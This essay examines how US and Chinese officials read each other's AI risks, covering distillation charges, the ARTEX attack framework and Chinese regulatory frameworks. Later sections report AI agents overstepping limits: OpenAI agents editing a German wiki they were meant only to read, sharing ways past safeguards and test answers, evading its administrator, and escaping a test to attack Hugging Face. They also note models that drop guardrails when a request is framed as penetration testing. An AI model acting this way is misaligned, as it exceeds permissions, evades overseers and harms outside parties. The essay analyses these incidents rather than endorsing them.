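Distrusting a plan because a rival supports it is sometimes reasonable. If two sides want opposite things, one side's enthusiasm for a plan is a reason for the other to look at it again, especially if the plan is too technical for most readers to judge. A rival's support is much weaker evidence against a plan when both sides would gain from it. Xiao writes that even where China and the United States fear the same AI risk, each first asks whether a joint measure would give the other an advantage. A working incident channel would help both countries, so Beijing's support for one should not count against it in Washington.

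### A laboratory announces a pause

Suppose a leading Chinese laboratory announces that it has paused training its most capable model for three months because of a safety concern. An American official could see this as prudence, because the laboratory noticed a warning sign and stopped in time. He could take it as proof that Chinese AI is out of control, since no company would give up three months unless something had gone badly wrong. Or he could see it as a trick to make American companies slow down while the work continues elsewhere.

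If an American laboratory made the same announcement, he would probably read it as prudence. If he has an enemy image of China, he can choose either of the other readings, and switch to the other when the first becomes hard to defend. He could also have called the Chinese laboratory reckless if it had carried on training. A Chinese official can do the same when an American laboratory pauses, and Chinese suspicion of Western warnings about extinction makes it easy for him to see the pause as a trick.

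The American response to Gorbachev's arms proposals is a close parallel. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, objecting that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The administration argued internally for more than a month, according to the National Security Archive, and Reagan's reply dealt only with the first part of the plan. The Heritage Foundation's *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit* judged that Gorbachev had a talent for packaging policies that "yield nothing of substance". This was a fair suspicion, since he had been in power for a year and had changed little. But that summer the Soviets let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near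 their main test site in Kazakhstan, which a government planning secret tests would have had every reason to refuse.

Similar evidence could help an official choose between readings of an AI pause:

| What to look for | If it is prudence | If control has failed | If it is a trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What came before | The model reached a danger threshold that the laboratory had published in advance | Unexplained outages, or complaints from outside victims | A negotiation, or a shortage of chips that would have stopped work anyway |
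| Computing power | The training run stops in an orderly way | Staff cut off machines suddenly, perhaps including unrelated ones | The work moves to another site or company |
| Outside evaluators | They can examine the model and the test results | They may get in late, after a clean-up | They see only what the laboratory selects |
| The restart | It follows a fix that others can check | It slips repeatedly, or staff abandon the model | It comes as soon as the rival slows down, or a new model appears suspiciously early |

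None of these signs is decisive. A laboratory might keep evaluators out to protect trade secrets, and a foreign government may not be able to see how a company uses its computers. The first two readings also overlap, because a laboratory that has lost control of an agent in a test is prudent to stop. In that case, an outsider most needs to know how soon the staff noticed and whether they managed to stop the agent. The official can also guard against his own enemy image with little effort, by writing down before the announcement what he would conclude from a pause and from no pause. If he would conclude the same thing either way, he isn't learning from what the rival does.

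### Can governments without bias end up in the same spiral?

Rationalist scholars doubt that psychology is needed to explain any of this. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) analyses states that reason correctly but do not know each other's motives. Some are greedy, and others want only security. Greedy states are more likely to arm, so it is reasonable to become more suspicious when a rival arms, even though frightened states arm too.

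A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance, before anything happens, that the rival is greedy. Suppose that a greedy state always arms, and that a state that wants only security arms with probability q. By Bayes' rule, once the rival has armed, the chance that it is greedy is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the observer's suspicion rises from 30 to 46 per cent, although nobody has made a mistake and the rival may be harmless. If the observer arms in response, the rival can make the same calculation about the observer.

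Butterfield's error fits into the same formula. Leaders who can't imagine that anyone fears them will think a peaceful rival has almost no reason to arm. If they put q at 0.1, their suspicion jumps to 81 per cent. On these numbers, the spiral would start without bias, but bias makes it much faster.

Kydd's argument also suggests how a state can reduce a rival's suspicion. Greedy and peaceful states can announce good intentions equally often, so an announcement should change nobody's mind. A costly signal, meaning one that a greedy state would rarely be willing to send, is better evidence. Suppose that six in ten peaceful states would make some large concession, but only one in ten greedy states would. An observer who saw a 46 per cent chance that a state was greedy should lower that to about 12 per cent after it made the concession. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005),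 Kydd argues that Gorbachev ended the Cold War largely in this way. He signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, announced in 1988 that he would cut half a million troops, and had withdrawn from Afghanistan by early 1989. Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, said in Moscow in 1988 that he had been talking about another era.

Gorbachev's cut of half a million soldiers left the Soviet Union less able to attack, whatever his reasons were, so it should have reassured even someone who gave him no credit for it. Dulles might have given him none on the grounds that the Soviet economy was failing and he had no choice, which may be partly true.

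Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), also argues that rational states can draw alarming conclusions from each other's weapons. He adds that a state can be both greedy and frightened. Threats make such a state more fearful and concessions encourage its ambition, so neither of Jervis's models is a good guide by itself. Where possible, a government would do better to protect itself in ways that don't threaten the rival.

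The rationalists have shown that a spiral does not prove bias, but bias may still be common. The Gorbachev experiment is hard to explain without some bias, because the pedestrians rated identical terms so differently. The two accounts also differ on how a government will respond to a signal that a hostile rival would be unlikely to send. A government that is merely uncertain should change its mind, while one with a rigid enemy image will find another explanation for the signal.

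A safety pause can be a credible signal, because a laboratory that was only pretending to care about safety would avoid giving up three months in a close race and letting outsiders confirm it. But Kydd and Glaser write about motives, and recklessness depends partly on competence. The pause would be good evidence that the laboratory takes the danger seriously, but it would not show that its engineers can control the model when they start again.

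## How do American officials describe Chinese AI?

American officials have called Chinese AI dangerous for about a decade, but the danger they describe has changed. At first they talked mostly about weapons. In December 2015 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, suggested that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link in any system and so would naturally drift towards full automation. In November 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, told a conference that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. In 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force said that Americans had a Judeo-Christian "moral compass" to guide their military use of AI, and that not everybody had one.

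A Chinese company did advertise a small armed helicopter in roughly the terms Esper described. But a sales brochure is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and weaker evidence of what the Chinese army would let it do. The opposite of Work's hypothesis could also be true, since a ruling party that worries about its army's loyalty has a good reason not to hand decisions to machines.

The two countries' stated policies also differ less than these remarks suggest. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them but requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, but it defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost nothing.

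Even if the charge were true, a drone that finds and kills the people its owners want dead would be doing what they intended, so they would not have lost control of it.

### Censorship and copying

By 2025 officials were talking mainly about chatbots. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. He did not name China in these passages, but he almost certainly meant it, because he compared the regimes' AI with cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

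Two months later the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on the Chinese company whose cheap model had startled American investors that January. The committee's main charges were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, altered its chatbot's answers to suit the party, had very probably copied from American models, and appeared to use advanced chips that the United States did not allow China to buy.

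Censoring an AI is almost the opposite of losing control of it. When a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen massacre, its developers have made it behave as the state requires. An official may reasonably object to that, and some Americans conclude that the world needs democratic AI instead. But a censored model is no more likely than an uncensored one to escape from a laboratory.

American officials' main complaint about Chinese AI in 2026 was theft through a technique called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In April the White House science office accused groups based mainly in China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to *Plusieurs mois après qu'Anthropic et OpenAI se sont plaints* (2026). In June Anthropic told a Senate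 committee that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with its models through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it is not a neutral source, but its figures are specific enough for an investigator to check.

In July, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent said that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen technology and could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named several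 Chinese companies in a joint advisory and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

China's commerce ministry replied that the charge had no basis in evidence or law, and that developers everywhere use distillation, including American developers who had learned from Chinese models. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) summarises and translates the reply. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't rebut the agencies' other accusations, that the companies got round access limits and broke the American companies' terms of use.

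Bessent has been inconsistent about whether China can get ahead of the United States in AI. Seth reports that in June Bessent ranked the risk of China getting ahead above concerns about safety or jobs. On the day of the September advisory, he told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", which would rule out the risk he had put first in June.

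| Date | Speaker | Charge | Danger named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Esper | Chinese companies sell drones advertised as fully autonomous | Misuse by a state |
| February 2025 | Vance | Authoritarian regimes use AI to censor, spy and arm themselves | Censorship, theft, misuse |
| April 2025 | House Select Committee | DeepSeek collects data, slants answers and copies American models | Spying, censorship, theft |
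| June 2026 | Bessent | China could overtake the United States | China getting ahead |
| July 2026 | Bessent | Chinese companies copy American models | Theft |
| September 2026 | FBI, NSA and CISA | Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale | Theft |
| 12 November 2026 | Bessent | Iran used a Chinese model, and Chinese models lack guardrails | Misuse, weak guardrails |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent | Any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models | Misuse |

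None of these speakers accused China of losing control of an AI. Bessent came closest to calling Chinese developers reckless when he complained about guardrails, but his complaint was about misuse.

### Seven hundred refrigeration systems

Bessent first made the complaint about guardrails when discussing the attacks on French supermarkets. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed refrigeration settings at about 700 commercial sites in France so that cabinets heated up instead of cooling. At least 15 fires broke out. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) puts the food losses at tens of millions of euros and reports that the attackers also targeted small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. In early November, a second wave hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and some refrigerators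 at French blood banks.

On 9 November the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. French spy and cyber agencies published a joint report naming a unit called Shahid Kaveh and three of its alleged members. According to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, the agencies relied on three kinds of evidence:

- They tied the attack to particular servers and other digital infrastructure.
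- The method matched earlier attacks by the same unit.
- The attackers had left traces of Farsi on the infrastructure.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur adds that the same infrastructure had been scouting other industrial equipment, and that claims of responsibility appeared online from 13 October.

The evidence is circumstantial. A careful impostor could plant traces of Farsi, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion. But the separate clues all point to Iran, and three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had privately linked the attacks to Iran at least two weeks earlier. Iran denied involvement, and its foreign ministry said France was trying to distract from its own policies and blame outsiders for badly managed infrastructure, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026).

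The first American reaction was also about Iran. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was in Paris when Barrot spoke. He said he was not surprised, since Iran had "done things like this for a very long time", according to The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*.

Three days later, at the Heritage Foundation in Washington, Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model", and said Iranians using a Chinese model was probably the worst of all worlds, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He put the number of shops at 150 but did not name the model. He was due to discuss AI with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, within days. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

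China's response came in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, where Hu Dingkun's commentary *正听* (2026) called the claim a baseless smear. Hu writes that he searched the French investigation and the advisories of American, German and Swedish agencies and found no mention of a Chinese model. He also cites a British cyber official who said that the attackers had exploited known flaws in old equipment, which takes no advanced AI. Hu is a partisan source, but the known French evidence is consistent with his account, since none of the reported grounds for blaming Iran involves an AI model. Cybersecurity experts had also told Reuters that the attack looked easy.

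Bessent could still be right. Hackers run a language model on their own machines or rent access to one, so a hacked refrigerator would hold no trace of it. Investigators would be more likely to find evidence on the attackers' servers or in the records of whoever hosts the model, and American intelligence may have seen some. Bessent's department had imposed sanctions on two of the three named Iranians in 2024, so it knew something about them. But French investigators examined the attackers' infrastructure closely enough to find Farsi there, and they have not reported any signs of a Chinese model. The claim that Iran was responsible has reasonable support, but no one has published evidence that a Chinese model was involved, so that claim rests only on Bessent's word.

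Before Bessent spoke, Beijing had treated the attack differently, as a danger to any country with connected machines. On 28 October China's Ministry of State Security published an article that used the spoiled food in France as a warning to Chinese readers, Global Times reports. The ministry advised them to use strong passwords and to keep industrial equipment off the open internet where possible.

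### ARTEX

The evidence against Chinese models is much stronger in the case of ARTEX, an attack framework that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. ARTEX is software that connects a separate language model to existing hacking tools. The operator describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents plan the steps and carry them out with little further help. Security professionals use such frameworks for penetration testing, in which they attack a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses, but criminals can use them too.

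An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July, according to *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026), or in August, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. In a statement on 8 October, the developer blamed malicious users for abusing the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer later removed it from GitHub, but other people had already copied it. In November ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a professional version, though Microsoft does not link the company to any attack.

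On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of important industries around the world. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and people with little technical skill could attack several targets at once. The security firm Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thought the true number of installations was probably much higher.

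ARTEX works with any model, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. But when the FBI analysed copies that attackers controlled, it found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI said this was because they were capable enough, cheap, and had no observable guardrails "when framed for penetration testing", meaning when an attacker claimed to be testing security. This is the best public support for Bessent's complaint about guardrails, and it fits with tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones.

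Still, it doesn't show that Chinese models generally lack guardrails. Hu writes that Moonshot removed data on cyberattacks and cyber defence from two stages of training before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and that Tencent took similar steps with Hy4. Outsiders would need to test how well the companies' measures work.

An ARTEX attack may involve China because a Chinese engineer wrote the framework, because the model is Chinese, or because the hackers are. One does not imply the others. Microsoft found North Korean groups using ARTEX alongside Chinese ones, and a North Korean hacker could run the Chinese engineer's software on an American model. The claims about Chinese hackers also vary a great deal in quality:

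| Claim | Source | How well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in attacks that included a breach linked to the software company ConnectWise | Microsoft | Well: a named company describes a specific campaign that it investigated |
| The Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon have added ARTEX to their tools | Microsoft | Fairly well, but with less public detail |
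| Several groups with ties to China used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models | Amazon | Well for a link to China, but not for orders from the state |
| Hackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial companies | CrowdStrike | Well for the use of ARTEX, but CrowdStrike calls the attacker unknown |
| Hackers tied to China breached CIA and FBI systems | Unnamed US officials | Poorly so far |

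Microsoft runs the email and cloud services that many victims use, so it can watch attacks directly. But it is only one source, and outsiders can't fully check its conclusions because it keeps much of the underlying data private. The White House confirmed in 2024 that Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American telephone companies. Those break-ins make the group's interest in a new tool unsurprising, but they don't independently confirm that it used ARTEX.

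The most serious claim, if true, is that suspected Chinese hackers used ARTEX to get into several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. The New York Times reported this on 4 December, citing US officials. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither the FBI nor the Chinese embassy immediately commented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Officials often can't discuss such a breach on the record, so their anonymity doesn't make the story false, but readers can't judge how they know who the hackers were. Reuters' summary also doesn't identify the model that ARTEX was running.

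### Does every AI attack come from a Chinese model?

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that foreign models, mostly Chinese, had spread around the world, and that any AI-based attack seen today originates in them. Taken literally, the claim about attacks is false. A week earlier, the FBI had called Chinese models the most common in the copies of ARTEX it analysed, not the only ones. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that Chinese state hackers used its own model, Claude, in an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. And in the 2026 attacks where American companies' agents reached Hugging Face and other outsiders, the agents ran on American models.

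The ARTEX evidence supports the more modest claim that criminals now prefer Chinese models, but the sample may be skewed. ARTEX is a Chinese engineer's tool, so its users probably include an unusually high share of Chinese speakers, who may choose Chinese models because they know them. Hackers who prefer American models may be using other software. A fair comparison would count the models used in a broad sample of AI-assisted attacks, whatever the tool, and nobody seems to have published one.

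Weak guardrails don't fully explain why hackers prefer Chinese models. The FBI also mentioned capability and price, and many Chinese models have open weights, which appeal to hackers whoever the developer is. If American companies released equally cheap and capable open-weight models, many hackers would probably use those too. Bessent's charge is therefore partly about how Chinese companies distribute their models, not just how carefully they train them.

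### Would a lead protect the United States?

Folha de Pernambuco reports that in the same interview Bessent said America's best defence was to keep its laboratories at the frontier, because they would then supply the means to protect the country from foreign models. A sensible argument for this is that a more capable model can find weaknesses in software before an attacker does and monitor a network faster than human staff can. If the defender's model is better than the attacker's, the defender should catch more.

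But the defender also has to act on what the model finds. The company behind many of the French refrigeration units said that several were obsolete or running outdated software. An excellent American model could have identified this, but the supermarket owner would still have had to buy a new controller. Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and doesn't conceal its activity by default. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that such frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and having someone monitor alerts, would stop many of these attacks whoever has the best model.

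China could also steal the models that give America its lead. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that the leading American laboratories were at or just below the third of five levels on a widely accepted security scale from the RAND Corporation, which would leave their models vulnerable to state-backed hackers. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is accurate, Beijing as well as Washington may end up with the most dangerous model of a laboratory that races ahead without better security. American progress can also help China through distillation, which Bessent has complained about, because a Chinese company that learns from a stronger American model ends up with a stronger model of its own.

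An American lead could still help against foreign hackers if laboratories kept their models secure and other companies kept their equipment up to date. But this argument applies only to attacks that people direct, not to control of the American models themselves.

### Statements about a shared risk

American officials have also described dangers that apply to their own country's AI. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from the first international summit on AI safety, which mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. A year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 a congressional commission on AI had recommended seeking such a commitment from China, although it expected any Chinese promise about autonomous weapons in general to be empty.

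The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it makes no exception for American models. The plan also tells officials to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. It therefore presents censorship as a Chinese problem, but the difficulty of understanding AI as a problem for everyone. The definition in the October 2026 guidance on control incidents also applies to both American and foreign agents.

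Bessent himself announced the incident channel with China on 10 November, two days before his speech about the refrigerators. In the CNBC interview he said that the rivalry did not rule out understandings with Beijing, declined to call himself a hawk or a dove, and said that the United States wanted to reduce risks rather than cut ties. In June he had said he thought China would talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". If he is right, the American lead brought Beijing into the talks, and every success in them becomes a reason to keep racing. But Beijing could also have agreed to talk because it fears the same accidents, and its willingness to talk does not by itself show why it agreed.

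His accusations can be consistent with his diplomacy. If he thinks Chinese models are helping criminals and Iranians, he has good reason to ask Beijing to restrain them. But Washington would also have to use the incident channel to warn Beijing about American AI agents that had got loose, and in his reported remarks of 12 and 20 November he gave no sign that he expects to send such a warning.

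## How do Chinese officials and state media describe American AI?

When Chinese officials describe what they want from AI, they almost always call for it to be "safe and controllable". On 15 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was working to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

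The phrase "safe and controllable" is older than the present worry about AI and is ambiguous. The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure". In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use more "safe and controllable" technology, mainly because it was concerned about interference by foreign suppliers and spies. An official who calls a Chinese model controllable may therefore mean that people can stop it when it misbehaves, which is a claim about loss of control, or that no foreigner can tamper with it or cut off the supply, which is not.

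### Documents that name no rival

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control in that first sense since 2024. They have published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to the risks of AI and how to reduce them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the first two, and The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) the third:

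- The edition of September 2024 did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.
- Framework 2.0, of September 2025, added that an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.
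- Framework 3.0, of September 2026, warned that AI had already shown a tendency to accelerate its own progress, which could take it beyond human control.

These passages are about AI in general, not American AI. In May 2026 Chinese regulators also issued guidelines for AI agents, in which they listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines suggest that Beijing does not think Chinese AI is already under control, but they don't show whether Chinese laboratories follow them.

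The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in Shanghai in July 2025, names no rival either. It includes "safe and controllable" among its principles, asks countries to share information about risks, gives the United Nations a central role, and promises to help poorer countries. Readers could still see a contrast with the United States, because the Trump administration had published its own plan three days earlier under the title *Winning the Race*.

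Guo made the contrast more openly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and warned that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Asked about this on 14 September, Guo complained of people "spreading threat narratives", in the English wording of Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reports that when a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate the next day, he said that the faster AI develops, the sooner governments must improve their measures against loss of control, and that no single country or company could manage the problem alone. Across the two answers, Guo dismissed the American warning as hostile but accepted much of the danger it described.

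### The Terminator and the hacker

The Defence Ministry has gone further and blamed the United States for a possible loss of control. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the American armed forces for "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said this risked "technological runaway" and that the future shown in *The Terminator* could one day come true, as Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) reports. TRT World's fuller account, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, adds that he said people must keep control of all such weapons.

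Jiang had some grounds for concern. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. But the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use does not prove that it lets algorithms decide whom to kill, and its directive still requires human judgment. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the Chinese army meets the standard Jiang set for the Americans.

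Jiang Tianjiao, an academic at Fudan University, made the same argument less dramatically in an interview with the state newspaper China Daily (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). He said that current language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons and that American military AI could set off an arms race. The first point is technical and would apply equally to a Chinese language model in a Chinese weapon.

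China's intelligence chief, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical computer systems. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself (Li, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, 2026). People who spoke to Bloomberg said Chinese officials worry that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon and wonder why Anthropic won't let China use it for ordinary purposes (*China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026).

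Chen fears that Americans will use their AI skilfully against China, while Jiang Bin fears that they will lose control of it. Both could be right about different systems, but a reader who already distrusts Washington can accept both claims without asking how well Americans control their models. An American can similarly believe that China is both cunning and careless.

### How Chinese readers learned about the German wiki

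OpenAI's incidents gave Chinese officials and editors better material than films did. One took place on DseWiki, a German programming site that volunteers edit, like Wikipedia. In May 2026, OpenAI agents were doing timed tasks that required finding information on the web. OpenAI had meant them only to read web pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The agents discovered that they could edit DseWiki and began leaving each other messages there.

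OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. They shared ways to get around OpenAI's safeguards. When the administrator began deleting their pages, they created backups, which they named so that the pages would survive if someone deleted in alphabetical order. In late August, researchers worked out what had happened, and Reuters first reported it in September.

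On 17 September the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published a WeChat article about the wiki. Global Times summarised the article in English. The ministry described agents that introduced themselves with labels such as "OAI researcher No. 26", shared answers to test tasks and divided up the work of evading the administrator. It was most concerned that once one agent had learned a way round a restriction, it could teach the rest.

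Most of the article would apply to agents from any country. The ministry advised readers to limit what agents are allowed to do, stop any agent that exceeds its permissions, and keep the records. It also criticised the companies involved, which had reportedly noticed the strange activity within weeks but had not issued a specific public warning. The ministry said similar activity then appeared on another foreign site.

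The complaint about late disclosure may be only partly fair. The Next Web writes that nobody noticed the agents until late August, which doesn't match the ministry's account. In another case, Channel 4 News reports that OpenAI agents broke into Australia's healthcare system in June, and that OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September. Slow discovery is less dishonest than concealment, but it reflects worse on OpenAI's control of its agents.

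In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Coverage of the attack varied much more. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about China, compared several examples. On Weibo, a social network similar to X, state-led channels promoted the hashtags "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered this, because Chinese editors know that patriotic stories attract readers.

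Science and Technology Daily covered the incident much more soberly and did not present it as an American failing. The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes the newspaper, so it is closer to the government than a hashtag is, though its articles are not policy statements. Its report of 29 August drew on OpenAI's account and on an independent investigation by two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The newspaper pointed out that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and asked how anyone could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from making it worse by working together.

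In another article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, who recommended treating every agent as a possible insider threat, with limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Zhou Hongyi, who co-founded the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, was most struck by the agents' persistence. He wrote that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and need only one success.

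### Did a Chinese model rescue Hugging Face?

The second Weibo hashtag refers to the most popular Chinese version of the Hugging Face story, in which American AI attacked an American company and a Chinese model saved it. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the model, GLM-5.2, had "saved the day". GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Wei, a former chief correspondent for the state broadcaster CCTV, told the story in the South China Morning Post in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026).

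Part of it is true. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to go through their records of the attack. When they uploaded the details to leading commercial models, the guardrails flagged the material as a hacking attempt, and the models were little help. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it did the work.

But the model seems to have been used mainly to investigate the attack afterwards. Despite its headline, Wei's article says only that the model analysed the attack, traced abnormal behaviour and supported the emergency response. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who studied the reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood, wrote that he had seen no evidence of open models providing significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk came to the same conclusion. The main evidence against this is a remark to CNBC by Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, that the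 company had used the model to analyse the attack and had contained it very quickly with its help. Unlike Patel, Jernite was there, so it is probable but not certain that the model was used mainly after the attack.

Some people who want the two countries to cooperate also repeated the mistake. Xiao, the Tsinghua University scholar, wrote in Foreign Policy on 31 August that the escaped agent "was ultimately contained with assistance from" the Chinese model. She used the story to argue for international cooperation, not to show that Chinese AI was better.

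Even if GLM-5.2 had stopped the attack, this would not show that Chinese developers can control their models, only that Hugging Face could run the model privately and that it did not refuse to discuss hacking. Bessent complains about much the same qualities when criminals use Chinese models. If a guardrail doesn't distinguish investigators from attackers, loosening it so that it doesn't obstruct investigators also helps attackers.

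### Are American warnings meant to hold China back?

Channel 4 News reports that many people in China think American AI executives predict human extinction partly to serve themselves and partly to hold China back. Their best evidence is a policy paper that Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, which describes two possible futures for 2028. Anthropic preferred the one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of the rules. To achieve this, it recommended tighter export controls on AI chips, less Chinese access to American models, and more promotion of American AI abroad.

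In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026) call the paper lobbying. They cite an estimate that Anthropic charges dozens of times as much as DeepSeek for the same amount of text, so it would gain if Washington weakened its cheaper competitors. When Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, he also urged continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China.

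The suspicion has support close to the government. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV that Bloomberg says often signals official thinking, published a long attack on Anthropic. The post, published in translation by Sinocism (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), contrasts Amodei's hopes for humanity with his company's plan to go public on the promise of a market worth more than $30 trillion. It also repeats a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. According to Bloomberg, the post described American proposals for AI "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined, and called on Washington to prove, before any substantive talks, that American companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure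 and audit rules.

Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua, makes a more careful case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong observes that American institutions write most of the standards for judging whether a model like Mythos is dangerous, and that access to it follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Technical terms for safety can then also serve as tools of industrial policy. Some Americans share part of this suspicion. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter by an American who translates Chinese writing on AI, compares Anthropic's views on China to religious dogma.

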